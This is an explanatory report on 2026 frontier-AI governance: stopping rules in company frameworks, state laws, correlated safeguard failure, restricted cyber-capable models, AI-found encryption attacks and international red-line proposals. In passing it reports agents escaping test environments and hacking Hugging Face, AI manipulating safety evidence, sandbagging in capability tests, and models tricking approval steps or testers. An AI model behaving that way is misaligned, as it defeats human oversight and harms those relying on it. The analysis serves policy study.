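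Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, however, Google DeepMind could make a model that had reached a critical level generally available only after a company governance body approved its *safety case*, a structured argument that the safeguards are sufficient. The company said it might not follow the framework if other developers did not adopt similar rules. It published version 3.1 in April 2026. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new version's higher security standard but criticises its reliance on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

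| Framework | Who decides whether to stop | Main evidence | Whether stopping is binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | The organisation concerned | Its own assessment, against its own tolerance for risk | No |
| EU code of practice | The developer; the Commission can step in | Tests against risk tiers defined in advance, generally with outside evaluators | Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties are enforceable |
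| Anthropic | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust | A risk report, with outside review in some cases | Voluntary; promised only in situations that depend on competitors |
| OpenAI | Company leadership, with an internal advisory group; a board committee can overrule it | Capability tests and assessments of safeguards | Voluntary; requirements can loosen if a competitor's do |
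| Google DeepMind | A company governance body | A safety case | Voluntary; may depend on what other developers do |

### What the state laws add

Three American states have started to turn such voluntary rules into legal duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and decide whether their safeguards are adequate. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers.

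New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and it sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028.

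Neither California nor New York sets a level of risk at which a developer must stop. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that rule and brought the act closer to California's law.

Enforcing a company's published promises makes them more credible, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI address legal requirements in documents separate from their main policies. OpenAI (2026), for instance, published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU code, and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond what the law requires. Regulators may therefore find it harder to enforce a promise to stop that appears only in the main policy.

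### Illustration: three safeguards with a shared weakness

All these stopping rules depend on an estimate of how much risk remains after safeguards. Developers usually rely on several safeguards, so that one catches what another misses. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how such an estimate can go wrong.

Suppose that without safeguards a catastrophe would have a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, and that the limit is 1 in 100,000. The developer has three safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten, and the catastrophe happens only if all three fail together. If their failures are independent, the chance of that is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 1,000. The yearly risk is then 1/100 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which just meets the limit.

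Now suppose that a single cause defeats all three safeguards 2 percent of the time, and that they fail independently the rest of the time. The chance that all three fail is:

0.02 + (0.98 × 0.001) = 0.02098

Multiplying this by the 1 in 100 chance of the catastrophe gives a yearly risk of about 21 in 100,000, which is 21 times the limit. The shared cause accounts for nearly all of that risk, so a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would only reduce it to 20 times the limit.

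Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal the problem. Each could still fail 10 percent of the time, with the shared cause responsible for 2 of those 10 percentage points, and the risk would still be more than 20 times the limit. The developer needs evidence about how often the safeguards fail together. To add no more than a tenth to the original risk, the shared cause could occur only about once in 10,000 times. A tester would need roughly 30,000 representative trials with no joint failures to be 95 percent confident of that. Even then, attackers would look for unusual cases that the trials left out.

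Real safeguards often share weaknesses. Anthropic (2026) describes four layers of protection against misuse that the company planned in 2024: access controls, filters that run while the model answers, slower monitoring of its output, and rapid repairs when someone gets around the other layers. All four protect only the copy of the model that Anthropic runs, so someone who steals the weights avoids them all. The filters and monitors are also AI models, and the same disguised request might fool several of them. Safeguards run by different people, such as a filter on a chatbot and customer checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA, are less likely to fail together.

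Different pieces of evidence for safety can also share a weakness. Anthropic's policy warns that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, they may have manipulated key evidence. Claude, the company's own AI, already reviewed part of the assessment in its *Risk Report* (2026). The report also gives many of its conclusions in words rather than numbers, for instance that catastrophic harm from one kind of hidden misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". That may be more honest than a made-up number, but nobody can check it against a limit of 1 in 100,000.

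### Charles Perrow and the accidents that design cannot remove

Designers can try to fix the shared weaknesses they know about, but the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems nobody can find them all. He blamed *interactive complexity*, which means that parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand, and *tight coupling*, which means that one failure leads to the next too fast for people to step in.

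His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a control room light suggested that it had closed. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water that the reactor needed.

Perrow thought adding safeguards often makes such systems worse, because each one adds parts that can interact. He also thought better management could not solve the problem. Complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled systems need strict central control, and he doubted that one organisation could provide both.

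He weighed how catastrophic an accident with each technology could be against the cost of doing without it. On that basis, he would have abandoned nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restricted some activities such as DNA research, and tolerated but improved others such as chemical plants and aviation. His argument is an engineering case for calling some technologies inherently unsafe.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, answered Perrow with studies of what they called *high-reliability organisations*. They looked at air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and US Navy aircraft carriers, where crews land planes on a crowded, moving deck with few serious accidents. These organisations trained constantly, used overlapping checks and encouraged people to report their own mistakes. In a crisis, authority passed to whoever knew most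 about the problem, then returned to the normal chain of command. They could therefore be both centralised and flexible, which Perrow had doubted.

Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of how the United States handled its nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and mostly agreed with Perrow. Although no weapon had detonated by accident, which seemed to support the high-reliability view, Sagan found a series of close calls and organisations that often failed to learn from them. Some of the close calls involved the warning and safety systems.

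Some AI development now resembles the systems Perrow worried about. Zinner reports that Anthropic warned investors it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as AI does more of the company's research, which is close to interactive complexity. Developers have more control over coupling. A company can switch off a chatbot on its own servers, but it has much less time to react if each model starts building the next as soon as training ends.

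Amodei wants a law that would slow this step down. Nolan reports that Amodei proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model could help develop the next one, and that Anthropic will try a 14-day version. In Perrow's terms, this would loosen the coupling and give people time to find a problem before it carries over to the next model.

The research on reliable organisations is less reassuring for AI than it first seems, because carrier crews repeat the same operations thousands of times and can learn from small mistakes, while AI developers replace their most important technology every few months and compete to do it first. But Perrow predicts only that accidents will happen, not how bad they will be. His argument supports giving up a capability only if a single accident could be catastrophic and people could manage without the benefits.

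### Moving thresholds and outdated bans

Most company frameworks rely on capability thresholds, and critics often say that nobody can measure capabilities precisely enough. Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires the pace of progress to double. Zinner reports that METR read an unredacted version of the company's August risk report and used its figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97. No measure of AI progress is good enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR thought the company might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

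Measurements can also come too late. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. Relying on forecasts, as the company did in November, avoids some of this delay, but outsiders cannot check forecasts they have not seen. The company wrote in February that even for a current model, ruling out that it had reached an earlier version of the threshold took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

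Another criticism is that developers can change the thresholds. Anthropic revised its definition of automated research in April and July 2026, a few months before announcing that it had met the threshold. In July it clarified that a steady rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. This was sensible because the threshold is meant to detect progress that keeps accelerating. Still, a company that sets a threshold, judges whether it has been met and decides how to respond can pass it without ever having to stop.

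*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that they work. A developer that has to be 99.9 percent sure may have to stop where one that needs to be only 60 percent sure can continue.

Developers defend flexible thresholds by pointing out that fixed ones quickly go out of date. In 2023 Anthropic planned to require stronger safeguards once a model showed certain abilities to copy itself and survive without human help. A year later it decided that the level of ability it had set did not justify those safeguards. It also dropped specific testing rules, such as using 1 percent of computing power to bring out a model's abilities, because new research could make them obsolete. It now considers fixed lists of controls for future models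 "overly rigid". If a legislature had written the 2023 rules into law, developers might have spent years guarding against the wrong ability.

That experience is good evidence against fixed, detailed tests and safeguards, but much weaker evidence against a fixed duty to stop. The EU code lets developers update their tests while forbidding them to go ahead when the risk is unacceptable. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should ideally judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. This would keep the flexibility but take the final decision away from the developer.

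Bans do not always become outdated quickly either, and the one on blinding lasers still makes sense because it forbids a specific purpose that has not changed. A general-purpose model has no single purpose to forbid, so a lasting ban might have to cover a process instead. In November, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters demanded a ban on *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build more capable AI. Such a ban would be hard to define because developers already use AI in much of their ordinary research. Amodei's waiting period would apply to the same process without banning it or requiring proof that a particular model was dangerous, but someone would still have to decide which models are "significantly more powerful" than the last.

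## AI that finds attacks on software and encryption: access restricted in 2026

Developers' frameworks provide for holding a model back until its safeguards are good enough. In April 2026 Anthropic did this with a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at breaking into software. By December the concern had spread to encryption, and the US government had reportedly asked AI companies to pause part of their research.

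### Claude Mythos Preview

InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model whose hacking ability came with large improvements in reasoning and coding. According to Quartz, Anthropic said the model could find and exploit software flaws by itself, better than all but the most skilled human researchers. Feedbagel's *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research* adds that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

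Anthropic gave only a consortium of technology companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme aimed to strengthen existing software against models like this one, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. It also published a 244-page account of the model's abilities. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published such an account for a model it wasn't selling, and it announced no plans to sell this one.

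Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. It also thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a wider release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). But on 9 June, about nine weeks after the first announcement, it released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class. Fable's safeguards are meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive areas of biology. Existing partners got Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted.

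Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists other changes in access. Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Export controls later interrupted access to Mythos 5 until the US government approved restoring it for a set of American organisations. Security teams and life scientists can now apply for the latest version, Mythos 5.2, through verification programmes.

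Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same model, so only safeguards keep most users from its most dangerous abilities. On a test of scientific research, Fable scores 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene, so the safeguards seem to hinder scientists only slightly. The company publishes no similar comparison for cybersecurity, where the gap should be large if the safeguards work.

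Restricting one model also doesn't confine the ability for long. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1, which scored 78.3 percent on a test of rediscovering known software flaws, to a small set of vetted organisations. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 81.3 percent on the same test with its safeguards off. Access controls can also fail. Feedbagel ran a headline that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos.

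OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra, which had reached the company's highest danger level for cybersecurity. OpenAI planned a broad release but at first limited the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

### Why the same ability helps defenders and attackers

A model that searches code for flaws helps both defenders and attackers, because they must find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it. A manufacturer can write one repair for all its customers, but each customer has to install it, and an attacker needs only one flaw on a machine that nobody has updated.

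Giving defenders access first lets them fix weaknesses before attackers have a comparable model. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, including on hospitals and water treatment plants, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They called this period "the defenders' window" in their letter, quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Some signatories were building the models they warned about, so they had some control over how long it would last.

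Spyware such as Pegasus relies on unfixed flaws. A model like Mythos could help phone manufacturers find and fix them, but a spyware vendor could use it to find new ones. A ban on this ability would deprive manufacturers of it too, and would be hard to carry out because finding flaws depends on the same understanding of code that makes a model a good programmer.

Encryption is harder to repair than ordinary software. If the mathematics behind an encryption method turns out to be weak, everyone who uses the method has to replace it, which can take years. Replacing it also doesn't protect messages that somebody has already copied. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later.

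### The published results on encryption

In July, Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method meant to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at finding such attacks, because the world was just moving to new encryption methods and AI could test them.

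On 30 November, Anthropic published further results on lattice cryptography, which underlies several of the new US standards for resisting quantum computers. It had shared them two weeks earlier with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers. The main result is an attack that would let a future quantum computer solve certain lattice problems in *quasi-polynomial* time, meaning that the work grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than exponentially.

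CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack is no practical threat to the current standards. The attack needs vastly more computation than older ones, which are already far out of reach. Even against the smallest versions of the standards, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. The attack's advantage also appears as one dimension of the lattice problem grows, but the standards keep that dimension fixed at 256 and add components to increase security.

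CIRG expects the attack to improve soon but still recommends continuing the switch to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break existing encryption with far fewer resources. Other results in the same release strengthened the case for a different, less efficient family of lattice methods, so the research also helped defenders decide what to rely on. The panel asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted attack and how much effort the companies had spent on each.

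### The unpublished findings and the reported pause

A separate set of findings remains secret. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US government cybersecurity bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", Matishak and Martin report, but the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to switch faster to quantum-resistant encryption. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported a faster switch, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

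The agencies did not name the affected systems, and outsiders began to guess. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him that P-256, a method used across much of the internet, was broken, though he added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that a lack of solid information causes panic, which could lead to rushed upgrades that take down important systems. But publishing details early can also do harm, and Knodel (2026) writes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that responsible communication sometimes means waiting.

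In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the AI companies told the government they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, and VandeHei says it is unclear whether all of them did. However, two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October.

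The same sources said the NSA was considering requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry. It might also demand a first look at significant findings and limit what commercial users can do. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

In their joint statement of 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They did not announce a pause. They were also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used encryption. These safeguards apply to internal models as well as commercial ones, so they may restrict the companies' own researchers.

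The companies defended testing their models' code-breaking abilities as "best practice", but they neither confirmed nor denied pausing any research. The November lattice papers don't show whether Anthropic paused its research, because it could have done that work before October.

### Shafi Goldwasser's case against slowing research

The joint statement cites Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure, in which AI companies coordinate with security agencies and cryptographers so that people have time to assess a discovery and protect the systems it affects.

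She opposes slowing the research itself. People trust encryption methods because they have survived serious attempts to break them, so less research would leave people relying on methods that nobody has properly tested. She also argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, made the same point to Reuters, saying, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

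The timescales support her. Geo News reports that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The pause has already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing the encryption in their own systems in the first half of 2027, while US government agencies have until 2035. A pause by American companies alone would therefore probably end their lead long before most systems were safe.

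The risk of theft is a better argument for a pause. A rival that cannot yet discover an attack might steal one, and VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could do this. During a pause, there would be no new results to steal. This risk supports a pause while the companies improve their security, but it is a weak reason for an indefinite one.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. If it sees a weakness first, it could exploit that weakness before anyone else can replace the affected encryption. Soghoian wants NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, to speak for the government on these matters instead.

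### What each step limited

The steps taken in 2026 restricted different things, and only some came with a known way out.

| Step | What it limited | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding Mythos Preview | Access to the model | Better safeguards; a public version followed in June |
| Safeguards on Fable models | Use for cybersecurity and biology | Vetted users can apply for versions with fewer limits |
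| Export controls on Mythos 5 | Access to the model | The government lifted them |
| Secrecy about the new findings | Publication and access to the findings | No public conditions |
| Encryption safeguards announced on 5 December | Use to develop new attacks | No public conditions |
| Pause reported by Reuters | Research | No public conditions |

A limit on research is the most far-reaching restriction, because it can stop a company from learning what its models can do. The reported pause resembles a moratorium, but if the NSA has set conditions for ending it, outsiders cannot check whether the companies have met them. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several AI models, and compares this to "a secret regulatory regime".

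### Models that users can download

Anthropic's restrictions work only while the company controls access to the model. It vets customers and by default keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days to look for misuse. As with image models, a developer that publishes the weights gives up these controls, and users can retrain their copies to remove refusals.

A danger can therefore be mitigable in a model that a company runs for its customers but not in an open model with the same ability. A developer that wants to publish the weights could try to keep the ability out during training, though this might make the model worse at programming. Otherwise it would have to rely on safeguards outside the model, mainly repaired software and stronger encryption, which protect against every model but take time to put in place.

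Open models also weaken the restrictions on closed ones. Once anyone can download a model as capable as Mythos Preview, vetting Anthropic's customers will do little to stop attackers, though it will still inconvenience defenders. If Chinese models are 90 days behind and their developers publish the weights, restricting access may give defenders a head start of only about three months.

The effect is smaller for attacks that need enormous computing power. The companies thought they would need a great deal of it to crack encryption, so a criminal with a downloaded model might fail where a state could succeed. Open models can also help defenders whom vetting leaves out, such as volunteers who maintain widely used software.

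### Unsafe to release for now

Anthropic came closest to treating the capability as inherently unsafe. In April it believed no available safeguard made a general release acceptable, which fits the definition, though only for general release. It still gave the model to selected companies, and by June it considered its safeguards good enough for a public release. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the safeguards had improved enough to justify this or the company had become more willing to accept risk. By September, both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason to release their best models.

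The US government went further if it did get companies to stop their research. But the rules it is considering would let people with security clearances continue, and the NSA would see significant findings first. The government seems to want to control who can use AI to break encryption, including itself.

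## Proposals for international red lines on AI

The companies and the US government that restricted AI hacking and code-breaking in 2026 can lift those restrictions whenever they choose. Several groups want states to agree on limits that no company or government could drop on its own. They call these *red lines*, categorical limits on what AI systems can do, how they behave or what people use them for.

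### The Beijing statement

In March 2024, AI scientists from China, the United States and other countries met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They proposed five red lines in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (IDAIS, 2024):

- An AI system should not be able to copy or improve itself unless a person explicitly approves and helps. This includes creating new systems at least as capable as itself.
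- It should not act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- It should not make people substantially better at designing weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
- It should not be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- It should not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

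The last line protects the rest, because a model that can fool its testers makes their results worthless.

To enforce the lines, governments would register AI models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. A country would need to pass an international audit of its rules before its developers could sell abroad. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, for instance through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs.

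The scientists wanted these tests ready before any model came close to a line. For cyberattacks, a model has probably already come that close. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI has described how a swarm of agents built by OpenAI broke out of its test environments and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Whether these agents crossed the line depends on what counts as serious losses, and IDAIS gave no figure for that. If states adopted the line now, they might have to choose between withdrawing existing models and moving the line.

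Zeng, Guan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, call the five lines somewhat ad hoc because no theory explains the choice. They start instead from how an AI disaster would unfold: something triggers a failure, the system starts to cause harm, and the harm spreads. Their first line would deny AI the capability to bypass or mislead human oversight. The others would stop it from helping anyone to monitor or manipulate whole populations without consent, changing the operating rules of infrastructure without authorisation, and independently researching technologies that do not benefit humanity. Their lines cover mass surveillance, which the Beijing statement left out. The line on research is very broad, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to define which technologies do not benefit humanity.

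### The Global Call and the superintelligence statement

In September 2025 two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. They urged governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. Signatories from leading developers include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation.

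The campaign doesn't endorse particular red lines and leaves that choice to scientists and diplomats, but it gives ten examples. Six concern uses of AI: control of nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, mass surveillance and social scoring, passing AI off as human, harm to children, and mass persuasion by systems more persuasive than human experts. The other four cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, unauthorised self-copying or self-improvement, and systems that people can't shut down after losing control of them.

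This openness makes the call easy to sign, but signatories may want quite different rules. The organisers also cite company frameworks, such as OpenAI's rule on halting development, as red lines already in operation. Those frameworks set conditions rather than categorical limits, because they let a developer continue once it judges its safeguards sufficient.

A month later the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a much broader statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build such AI safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI scientists, signed both this statement and the Global Call.

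The conditions for ending this moratorium are hard to apply because the statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus or how to measure public support. A regulator would also have to restrict training based on forecasts, before anyone had built the forbidden system. This is less of a problem for the Beijing lines, since a tester can at least try to make an existing model copy itself.

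### Red lines based on human rights

In *Drawing the Line* (2026), the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital starts from existing law. It distinguishes harms that better design or oversight can reduce from harms "inherent to a system's purpose" for which "no safeguard is sufficient". A red line is a clear prohibition on the second kind of harm.

The organisation argues that such prohibitions would create no new obligations, because human rights law already requires states to restrict practices that cannot be shown to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. The organisation sees broad agreement on banning biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing, and systems designed to manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. The EU has already banned or restricted versions of each.

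This definition comes closer than any other proposal to the idea of an inherently unsafe capability, but it concerns a system's purpose rather than its capabilities. Social scoring is a purpose, whereas a developer might find that a model built to write software can also copy itself. The definition therefore doesn't cover most of the dangers on the Beijing list.

### Capabilities, behaviours and uses

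The proposals include limits on behaviour as well as on capabilities and uses. A behaviour limit applies to what a system does, including things nobody asked for, whereas a capability limit applies even if the system never uses the ability. The table sorts some of the proposed red lines by their wording.

| Proposal | Line | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | Self-copying or self-improvement without approval | Capability |
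| Beijing statement | Unduly increasing its own power | Behaviour |
| Beijing statement | Substantial help with weapons of mass destruction | Capability, judged by what users gain |
| Beijing statement | Damaging cyberattacks without human direction | Capability |
| Beijing statement | Consistently misleading designers or regulators | Capability |
| Global Call | Systems that nobody can shut down | Capability |
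| Global Call | Handing nuclear launch decisions to AI | Use |
| Superintelligence statement | AI that outperforms all humans | Capability |
| Global Partners Digital | Social scoring and predictive policing | Use |

The campaigners blur the first two categories. The Global Call's organisers explain "behaviours" as what AI systems can do, which is a capability. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay promoting the campaign on the OECD's AI policy site, instead describes behaviours as actions a system must never take, even on instruction. Zeng and colleagues summarise the Beijing line on cyberattacks as a ban on carrying them out, although IDAIS wrote that no system should be "able to" do so.

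Some red lines fit more than one category. A ban on impersonation can be a use limit, which forbids anyone to direct a system to impersonate a person, or a behaviour limit, which forbids the system to claim to be human, whatever its user wants. The essay treats surveillance the same way. A use limit forbids deploying AI to watch public spaces, while a behaviour limit requires an AI agent to refuse to track the neighbours even if its owner asks it to improve home security.

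### Self-copying under three different rules

Suppose an AI model could copy its own weights to a rented server and start running there. States could word a rule against this in three ways, and each would require an inspector to measure something different.

Checking compliance with the rule "An AI system must not be able to copy itself" means testing an ability. Testers would give the model tools and a realistic practice environment, tell it to copy itself, and record how far it gets in obtaining its weights, finding a computer and keeping the copy running. Success would prove that the model has the ability, but failure would be much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because better tools or instructions might have worked, or the model might have underperformed on purpose.

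The inspector also has to know whether "able" describes the model alone or the model together with the security around it. Any model that can program can easily copy a file, so the main obstacle to copying itself is access to its weights. A rule that covers the model alone would therefore forbid most good programming models. If the rule takes security into account, a model on a locked-down server could comply until somebody stole the weights. Publishing the weights would remove that protection.

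To enforce the rule "An AI system must not copy itself without approval," an inspector would compare a record of every copy with a record of every approval. Developers routinely copy models between servers, so a copy alone is not a violation. The records would have to be tamper-proof, and they might omit a copy running on somebody else's computer. The inspector could also detect a violation only after it had happened.

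To prevent the first violation, the inspector has to predict how the model will behave. If 3,000 realistic tests produce no unapproved copy, the inspector can be 95 percent confident that the rate under similar conditions is below about 1 in 1,000. A model with a million chances a day to copy itself could still make up to about 1,000 unapproved copies a day at that rate. According to the essay on the OECD site, statistical limits are also not enough because attackers search for the unusual instructions that make a model misbehave.

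This rule also depends on who can give approval. If any user can, a criminal could download a model and tell it to spread from one computer to another without breaking the rule.

Under the rule "Nobody may use an AI system to make it copy itself," an inspector investigates people by looking at the instructions they gave and what they were trying to achieve. The rule covers people who deliberately make a model copy itself, but nobody breaks it if a model does so without being told to, which is the possibility that most worries the scientists.

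The Beijing statement and the Global Call combine the first two versions, since both object to a system that can copy itself without approval. Under that wording, a model may be capable of copying itself as long as it cannot get around the approval step. An inspector would mainly test that step, for example by checking whether the model can reach its weights by another route or trick an employee into agreeing. Such testing is more practical than proving that a programming model cannot copy a file, and it gives more protection than reading records afterwards.

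### Whether developers could prove compliance

As the essay on the OECD site points out, self-copying is one of the easier lines to define because it involves identifiable actions. Power seeking is harder to define because a persuasive answer slightly increases a system's influence, and an agent may need more computing power for a harmless task. The essay suggests defining power seeking as any action that substantially increases the system's ability to achieve goals in future. That definition might also cover installing a useful program, so regulators would need a list of exceptions.

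The essay, like IDAIS, puts the burden of proof on developers. It concedes that for many systems based on large language models, developers "probably" cannot prove that the systems will not cross a red line, because they do not understand the models' inner workings well enough. Under a strict red line, those systems would have to stay off the market until someone found a safer design.

The essay accepts that consequence. It compares AI with nuclear power, where an operator must show that the chance of failure is extremely low, even if nobody yet knows how to build a plant that safe. The comparison is persuasive for a red line that could kill millions if crossed, but much weaker for impersonation, where the same standard could remove a useful chatbot because it might occasionally claim to be human.

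Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more optimistic about verification. They argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. An auditor can check whether a company registered a training run or waited for approval without predicting what the model will do. Such rules are easier to enforce than most red lines, but a company could follow them and still produce a dangerous model.

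### Supporters and opponents

The leading developers support some limits. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways to verify compliance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep those systems safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Altman's principle resembles the burden of proof in the Beijing statement, but OpenAI currently judges the evidence about its own models.

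Amodei's example is a use limit, which burdens a developer the least because the model can keep its knowledge of biology. But use limits can still cost a company money. The Global Call's organisers cite Anthropic's $200 million contract with the US Department of War. Early this year the company refused to drop terms restricting the use of its AI for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

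Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing AI incidents, but he warned the Security Council against decisions based on fear and science fiction. He considers the biggest risk to be unequal access to powerful AI, both between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. That concern is a good objection to a capability limit that exempts governments or approved companies, since the limit would increase the inequality, but a weaker objection to one that applies to everyone.

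The US government opposes international control of AI in principle. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, and that his government would encourage the technology rather than restrain it, while watching it closely (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that rapid progress was no reason to pause, and warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Shang and Tan, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026).

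The US administration prefers self-regulation. In late September, technology executives signed an accord that Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) calls "morally binding". According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to develop AI at full speed, while executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown.

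Russia agrees that humans must keep control of AI but says that each state should choose its own controls and that any international dialogue must proceed by consensus. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that China has called for shared global governance, though its ambassador also wants development to count as much as security.

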